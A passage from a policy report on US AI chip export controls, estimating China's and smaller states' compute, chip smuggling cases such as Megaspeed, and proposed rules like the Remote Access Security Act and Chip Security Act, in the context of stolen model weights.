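The control would have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of certain models abroad. A thief would have ignored it, but it might have made theft slightly harder by limiting the number of foreign data centres where developers could keep copies. After a theft, a cloud company or broker that knowingly handled the weights might have broken export law as well as hacking and trade secret laws, which would have given BIS grounds to cut it off from American chips. This would have been more useful against a middleman who wanted to stay in business than against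 an intelligence agency.

The control would also not have covered many of the models a thief might want, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the control's threshold of 10^26 training operations. It might still have covered some of the largest, including Claude Fable 5.0 if Nesov's guess is right.

A fixed threshold like this becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take only about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but it would have had to keep doing so, and each reduction would have brought more developers under the rule.

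The government can still restrict particular models without 4E091, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls renting only indirectly, through the supply of chips, because current law gives BIS authority over exports but not clearly over remote use. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access in much the same way as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary has determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

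The bill would remove several limits of the present rule. The department could regulate rentals inside the United States, and could act against a provider that already had all its chips. The bill sets no minimum amount of computing, so its regulations could in principle cover a rental of two dozen chips. It also covers access that results from recklessness or negligence, although it leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged. A provider that carelessly rented chips to a thief might then face a civil penalty even if nobody could prove that it knew who the customer was.

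The bill is not yet law. According to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August. Senator David McCormick introduced a matching bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee.

Congress has given more attention to other chip bills than to the Remote Access Security Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that senators planned to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but the Act was not among those named. Its chances may have improved since the Megaspeed scandal. On 24 November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing support in both parties for tighter controls,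 possibly enough to override a presidential veto. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, listed both remote access and smuggling as ways for China to obtain advanced chips.

The Cloud Security Act, a more modest proposal, might help against small-scale thieves. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the bill, which two members of the House introduced in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. A report could concern a customer renting far fewer than 757 H100s, such as one that paid through a chain of new companies and uploaded several terabytes of encrypted files on its first day. But the cloud company would have to notice the pattern and choose to report a paying customer.

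## How much compute could a state thief command anyway?

A state that steals model weights can run them on the AI chips it already has, and export controls cannot remove those chips. China has millions of them. Russia and North Korea have far fewer, though public data on their holdings is poor.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) is the most detailed public count of China's AI compute. It covers chips sold up to about the end of 2025 and converts them into H100-equivalents based on their eight-bit speed.

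| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these are inside China. A reader of the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million above.

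### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

Nearly half of the legally bought compute comes from 1.5 million H20s, which together count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. That total understates their capacity for running models, where each H20 produces a quarter to two-fifths of an H100's output, so together they could do the work of 370,000 to 600,000 H100s.

H200s could have added much more in 2026. In a report that year, the House Select Committee on the CCP said Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that might bring in over 400,000. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 would have increased the stock inside China by a third.

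Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. SemiAnalysis has since found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were newer models.

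Rented computing is even harder to count, because cloud companies rarely say who their customers are. One of the larger known deals gave ByteDance access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, or some 90,000 H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially, which is a very loose upper limit on how much China rents. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing, which fits ChinaTalk's figure.

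Before the November 2026 rule, IFP projected that this rented computing would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Much of that growth is now in doubt. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

### Huawei and the memory shortage

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, would produce 1.5 million of them that year. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 at eight-bit arithmetic, and the year's production is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s.

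The main limit on Huawei's AI chip output is memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers (silicon discs that each yield many chips) a month in 2026. Its baseline forecast for Huawei's processors required at most 20,000 a month. But most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory packed beside the processor, and China has only begun to make it.

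Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch estimates that 430,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips depend on that stockpile or on memory smuggled in 2025, 80,000 on newly smuggled memory, and only 240,000 on Chinese HBM.

The remaining 750,000 chips use slower memory, with less than half the H100's bandwidth. Huawei designed them to process input, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each fetch from memory, and saves its HBM for chips that generate output. A thief could divide the work in the same way. The chips with slower memory would suit a surveillance agency that mostly wants a model to read messages.

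Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on CXMT, China's main memory maker. Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The figure is 2.8 million, or 3%, when measured by memory bandwidth, which is often a better guide to how fast chips generate text. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch thinks plausible, Huawei might make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

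Other forecasts also show Huawei falling further behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still projected that its computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

Past forecasts have underestimated Huawei, however. The House committee cites US officials who thought it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while Epoch estimates that it made 800,000. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Huawei had used a front company to get about 3 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough to match the computing power of about a million H100s. That one enforcement failure gave China more computing power than Huawei now produces in a year.

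Huawei's output would be plenty for most uses of a stolen model, even at 1% or 4% of Nvidia's. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so 24 of them could hold a model the size of Kimi K3, and all 240,000 could hold 10,000 copies.

Adding Huawei's 2026 output to ChinaTalk's count gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2026, though some of the newest chips will not yet be running. Other Chinese chipmakers and further smuggling would raise the total. The calculations below use the lower figure of 1.8 million, which makes controls look more effective than they probably are.

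### Why estimates of the American lead differ

Published estimates of the American lead range from three times to 31 times, mostly because they count different things.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, projected in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a lead of about three to one. These totals count an H20 as equal to Nvidia's best chip. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, China's 4.6 million would be only about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. CSIS left out smuggled and rented chips, but it assumed that China had bought 790,000 A800s and H800s, while ChinaTalk puts the number at under 240,000.

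Heim instead compared computing power and estimated that the US lead was roughly tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Five American companies owned more than 70%, about 14 times as much. The 72% and 10% shares mentioned earlier, which also appear in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are based on where chips ended up, regardless of who owns them, and imply a sevenfold lead.

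The highest figure counts only new chips. In October 2025 IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its B300, the ratio would fall below four. China would keep the chips it already had, so even a perfect ban would take years to bring the ratio of total computing power close to 31.

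The most recent forecast, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), compares the American installed base (all working chips) with everything Chinese firms can use, including rented chips. If Washington strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200s, the American lead grows from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent computing through large American cloud companies, the lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, again depending on Chinese chip production. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely.

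The American lead in compute can double without China losing any chips. Suppose the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents and China has 5 million. If the American stock doubles and China's stays the same, the lead grows from 6-fold to 12-fold. Epoch's forecasts for Nvidia make it plausible that the United States will have 200 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Even with a 17-fold American lead, China would then have about 12 million, several times as many as now.

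The ratio matters in a race between two developers, but for most other uses of a stolen model only the thief's own stock counts.

### The share one stolen model would need

The table compares the compute a stolen K3-sized model needs with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China and an assumed 2,000 in a small state.

| Use of the stolen model | H100s or equivalent | Share of China's stock | Share of a small state's stock |
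|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for a few users | 24 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Reading a population's messages | 16,000–46,000 for a billion people, 400–1,150 for 25 million | 1–3% | 20–58% |
| Agents for a thousand AI researchers | 2,000–33,000 | 0.1–2% | 1–17 times the stock |
| Breaking into 10,000 networks at once | 4,000–36,000 | 0.2–2% | 2–18 times the stock |
| Building a successor within a year | Up to about 170,000 | Up to about 10% | Up to 86 times the stock |
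| A million fast agents | 400,000–800,000 | 22–44% | 200–400 times the stock |
| Agents for 100 million workers | 5.5 million–80 million | 3–44 times the stock | Out of reach |

Any one of the uses in the first four rows would take less than 3% of China's chips. Even if controls had halved its stock, each would still take under 6%. The controls start to matter when China wants to build a successor or run millions of agents. The state would then have to take chips from someone else.

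Beijing might not have to take many chips. Nick Corvino's ChinaTalk article *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems already use about 45,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino says he is least sure of this number. If it is roughly right, the state could run a stolen model for a thousand researchers by postponing some of its other work.

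A single site could also be enough. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but in theory it could run about 1.5 million slow agents on a K3-sized model. The real number of agents would be lower because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

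China has begun to set up ways to pool chips for larger projects. CSIS describes a national computing network, launched in 2022, that is meant to share capacity across the country as a power grid shares electricity. A party commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has directed technology policy since 2023. CSIS argues that China does not need as much total compute as the United States if it concentrates enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans.

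CSIS was considering training, which needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips. Copies of a stolen model can run separately, so the state could requisition a few hundred servers from each of several companies. But every additional site would mean more people who might reveal the theft. One large campus would be easier to keep secret, and CSIS suggests that China could hide a big cluster at an energy-intensive site such as an aluminium smelter.

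Chips rented abroad would be less useful for running a stolen model. Beijing can order a company in Shanghai to hand over its servers, but it can't easily do the same in Malaysia, and uploading stolen weights to a foreign data centre risks discovery. A state thief might therefore move ordinary commercial work abroad to free chips at home for the stolen model. The November rule makes this harder.

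### Are Chinese companies short of chips?

There is good evidence that Chinese developers can't get enough compute. An Asia Society commentary reports that Zhipu AI limited daily sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of their previous number after demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also regularly slows down or fails. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips, and that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity.

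The November rule has made matters worse. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba warned it might scale back its data-centre plans. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes a consultant who sees a lot of "untapped demand" for AI among Chinese businesses. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers facing both the new rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

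This is hard to reconcile with Corvino's estimate that all of China's inference, from chatbots to video surveillance, would need only 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Corvino assumes that chips installed for inference are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000, and adds 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 560,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the country's fleet is working at any moment, since many chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve, which brings the total to 2.8 million.

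The match with ChinaTalk's other estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. If most chips were idle, companies would probably be less desperate for more. Perhaps the idle chips belong to the wrong owners or are hard to use, or China has fewer working chips than the counts suggest.

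The difference matters less for a theft than one might expect. Even if China had only the minimum of 560,000, agents for a thousand researchers would take at most 6% of them. A million fast agents would take 70% to 140%, so the largest uses would quickly become impossible.

The shortage would constrain a company more than a state. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from their rivals. A start-up with a stolen model could struggle to serve it to paying customers. The government could give an intelligence agency priority over all these companies, though this would slow their chatbots and anger some executives.

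The chip shortage could start to limit state research if each researcher comes to use much more inference. If agents for a thousand researchers needed ten times as many chips as they do now, the upper estimate would be 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of the stock inside China. Experiments would need additional chips. Beijing could still supply all these chips, but it would have to shut down a noticeable part of its commercial AI industry.

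### States with far fewer chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China 15%. All other countries shared the remaining tenth or so, and even Britain, Germany and Japan played only marginal roles. The figures count machines by location and don't show who uses them. Still, the share located in countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea must be small.

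Controls therefore have more effect on what small states can do with a stolen model than on what China can do with one. If controls stop a state with 2,000 H100s from getting another 2,000, it may be able to support only half as many AI researchers as it otherwise could. The same 2,000 chips are about 0.1% of China's stock. A small state also can't make its own chips to replace missing imports, and it has few companies to requisition chips from.

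Russia is in a better position than North Korea, since it has large technology companies and data centres of its own. It could probably support a sizeable hacking or surveillance programme, though not a competitive AI industry. North Korea might have to rely on a few dozen chips. But 24 H100s, which fit in three servers, are enough to run one copy of the model, and so few would be hard to keep out even with a much stricter embargo.

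These states could also turn to China. Sixteen Ascend 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a K3-sized model, and the US government can't easily stop Huawei from sending them to Russia. China's own shortage makes large exports unlikely for now, but it could easily spare a few hundred chips for an ally. The Asia Society commentary warns that selling American chips to China would free some of Huawei's chips for export. Controls on China may therefore also limit what its allies can do, at least for uses that need thousands of chips.

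### Do controls make China self-reliant sooner?

Nvidia's leadership has long opposed tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who share his view argue that such controls push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. If Chinese developers can't use Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei gains customers, money and help in improving its own products.

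The argument has some support. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese companies seemed to introduce domestic chips faster as American controls tightened, and that developers began adapting their models to them. Epoch describes how this could reinforce itself, as laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips find faults and help fix them. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect domestic chips to replace Nvidia's and AMD's almost entirely. Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026) describes a plan to invest $532 billion over five years. The 9,800-exaflop target would equal about 10 million H100s at 16-bit precision.

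Chinese chipmakers could gain market share without making more chips. Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, so if its sales stopped, the domestic share would rise to nearly 100% even with no increase in Huawei's output.

Those who favour tighter controls reply that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. The Asia Society commentary notes that Beijing has spent heavily on its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. It also cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields only about a third as many working chips. The House committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as saying that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". On this view, imports help China while its own chips are inadequate but don't weaken its resolve to replace them.

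Beijing's treatment of the H200 is strong evidence for the second view. Washington was willing to allow the chips into China, but China held up 600,000 of them while urging companies to buy domestic ones. A government that does this during a shortage has probably already decided to accept fewer chips now for the sake of self-reliance. Controls may still speed up that effort by guaranteeing Huawei customers, but loosening them is unlikely to stop it.

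The two sides also tend to treat different controls as one policy. A ban on selling finished chips gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own, while controls on HBM and on the machines that make advanced processors limit their ability to do so. Epoch's forecasts suggest that memory, and later the quality of Huawei's processors, will limit production through 2030 however strong demand is. Washington could in principle let China buy more chips while keeping the controls on memory and machinery, or ban the sale of all three.

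Selling chips to keep China dependent is a bad way to limit the use of stolen weights. An H200 in Shanghai can run a stolen model for years, and Nvidia can't take it back. Renting gives the United States more leverage, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer. In Rhodium's scenario where Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, China would have more computing power in 2030 than under strict enforcement, but less of it would be available for a stolen model if Washington found out about the theft.

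## How much gets through by smuggling and front companies?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. A stolen model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 24 H100s, so the chips smuggled that year could run about 20,000 copies. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even its lower end is far more than most uses of a stolen model require.

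### Estimates by year

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI averaged two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and one from evidence of chips on sale in China.

For the first, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one, of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, particularly in the two largest cases. Taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of those two leaves about 189,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, and that about 25% of all smuggling has come to light. A simplified version of its calculation is then

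189,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 605,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all these inputs, gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and it is largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

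The table compares Epoch AI's combined results with earlier estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90% ranges. The earlier estimates come from CNAS for 2024 and from ChinaTalk for 2025 and the total.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI | Copies of a stolen model (from Epoch AI's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 6,600 (2,700–17,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 20,000 (7,900–54,000) |
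| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) | 28,000 (12,000–66,000) |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS (2025) described its result as an extrapolation from known cases. It estimated that smuggled chips made up 6% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 30%.

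The number of copies is also approximate, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and a copy needs memory. The difference is small for Nvidia's B200, which made up a large share of the chips smuggled in 2025. It counts as about 2.5 H100s and has a little over twice the memory of one. Older chips can hold more copies than one would estimate from their speed. For example, one case on Epoch AI's list involves 400 A100s, which count as only 126 H100s but could hold 16 copies if they were the 80-gigabyte version.

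By these estimates, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the rules had become stricter. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July. None of the estimates covers 2026, but the trade has not stopped. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

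### How the chips reach forbidden buyers

Most known smuggling begins with a legal sale. A company in a country with few restrictions buys servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and resells them to a broker who sends them on to China. The first buyer may be a real business that sells part of its stock, or a shell company set up for the purpose. The 400 A100s went through a firm called Janford Realtor, whose name suggests a real estate business.

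Once the chips are in China, sellers have little reason to hide, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. According to Epoch AI, in 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops. One seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. Two hundred H100s would hold eight copies of a stolen model.

Forbidden customers can also use chips that never enter China. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary may buy the chips through a front company, or a foreign data centre may rent them to a Chinese customer. Epoch AI's totals leave out this computing power, much of which was legal before the November 2026 rule.

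### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run nearly 5,900 copies of a stolen model. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they could run about 1,200 copies.

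The Supermicro charges are still allegations. In a smaller case, against Hao Global, a plea agreement supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China. That is more than twice as many as a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence, and they could hold 74 copies of the stolen model.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers and often uncover earlier shipments, but they rarely recover the chips. In the Supermicro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the charges became public. Throughout that time, a thief could have used chips from the earlier shipments.

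### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, founded in 2023, bought far more chips than anyone accused in those two cases. Epoch AI quotes a press investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, enough to run about 4,600 copies of a stolen model.

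The gap does not prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Some might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from zero to 50,000. Megaspeed also faced suspicion over renting computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules generally allowed at the time. The company denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce and Justice Departments published a timeline in November 2026. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

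Unnamed officials gave the New York Times a less flattering account, which Public Trust Tracker summarises in *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). By this account, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler, and the case later moved to the Justice Department at Justice's request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays the newspaper's report that Commerce's own inquiry then stopped. According to press reports cited by Rhodium Group, Commerce also spent months holding up a plan to blacklist Megaspeed, although the Treasury Secretary wanted it to act. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the official timeline does not mention the lawyer.

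On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS refuses such licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. Singapore's police had found no offence, though The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that they barred Megaspeed's former chief executive from re-entering the country and that inquiries continue. No US charges were public as of 1 December.

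Huang resigned in November after admitting a relationship with the same Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on the day of the blacklisting. Its chair had said only days earlier that it did not intend to, Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). In written testimony published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them.

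There is no public finding that the relationship influenced a sale or the investigation. The relationship matters for enforcement because BIS relies heavily on Nvidia, which holds the sales records and can refuse a customer long before the government does. In the seventeen months between the inspection of Megaspeed and its blacklisting, the main barrier to further Nvidia sales appears to have been Nvidia's own list.

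### Why smuggling is hard to detect

BIS has few people abroad. In 2025 one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with hundreds of data centres and some of the world's busiest ports. Officers can visit only a small fraction of buyers, usually with the host government's consent, and have to rely on tips and paperwork for the rest.

The paperwork is easy to falsify. A shell company costs little to register, and if BIS blacklists it, its owners can register another. Investigators then have to show that the new company belongs to the same people, often with records from several countries. Epoch AI reports that diverted chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which gives smugglers enough margin to cover the costs of setting up new companies.

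The biggest gap is that nobody routinely checks where chips are after delivery. An exporter reports the destination when the chips leave, but if the buyer sells them a month later, the exporter and BIS may not find out. Inspections tend to follow suspicion or unusually large orders, and they can fail. Epoch AI describes a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

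### Checking a chip's location

A chip could report its own location, but whoever controls it could falsify the report. A timing check is harder to fool because it relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The reply has to cover the distance both ways, so

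greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in three milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It could be almost anywhere in the southern half of peninsular Malaysia, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's key and answering from another machine.

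A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's CSET that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not two data centres in the same city.

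Nvidia already has similar software, a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool combines signal delays with server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small number compared with the 5.9 million chips Nvidia was on course to make in 2026 alone. The company has given no start date for the requirement. It also plans physical inspections, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

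These checks would make it harder to move thousands of chips unnoticed. If 50,000 chips stopped responding, or began responding from far away, Nvidia would know within days instead of waiting for someone to count servers. But a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or on a private network, and someone would still have to visit to find out why. A state running a stolen model would probably keep the chips offline anyway for secrecy.

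A location check also doesn't show how a chip is used. If a thief rented 24 chips in Malaysia, the chips would stay where they should be and pass the check.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a timing check or a "periodic" audit of the buyer's site.

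Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two sensible criticisms. The first is that buyers who know when auditors are coming can prepare for them, so audits need to be random or at very short notice. The second is that a year is a long time in AI. OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's hardest network test to passing it every time in much less than a year. The text also applies the requirement to exports and transfers, so it may not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

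The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to make customers use Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for a basic version of the check.

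The bill's prospects improved sharply on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. The package is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If it passes in December 2026 with the one-year deadline unchanged, the location requirement may not take effect until December 2027.

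### Customer checks by cloud companies

The November 2026 rule's ownership checks should work reasonably well for large rentals. A company that wants 5,000 chips for two years has to negotiate a contract, show that it can pay and deal with the provider's engineers for months. A provider that asks about the company's owners, funding and purpose has a good chance of noticing if something is wrong.

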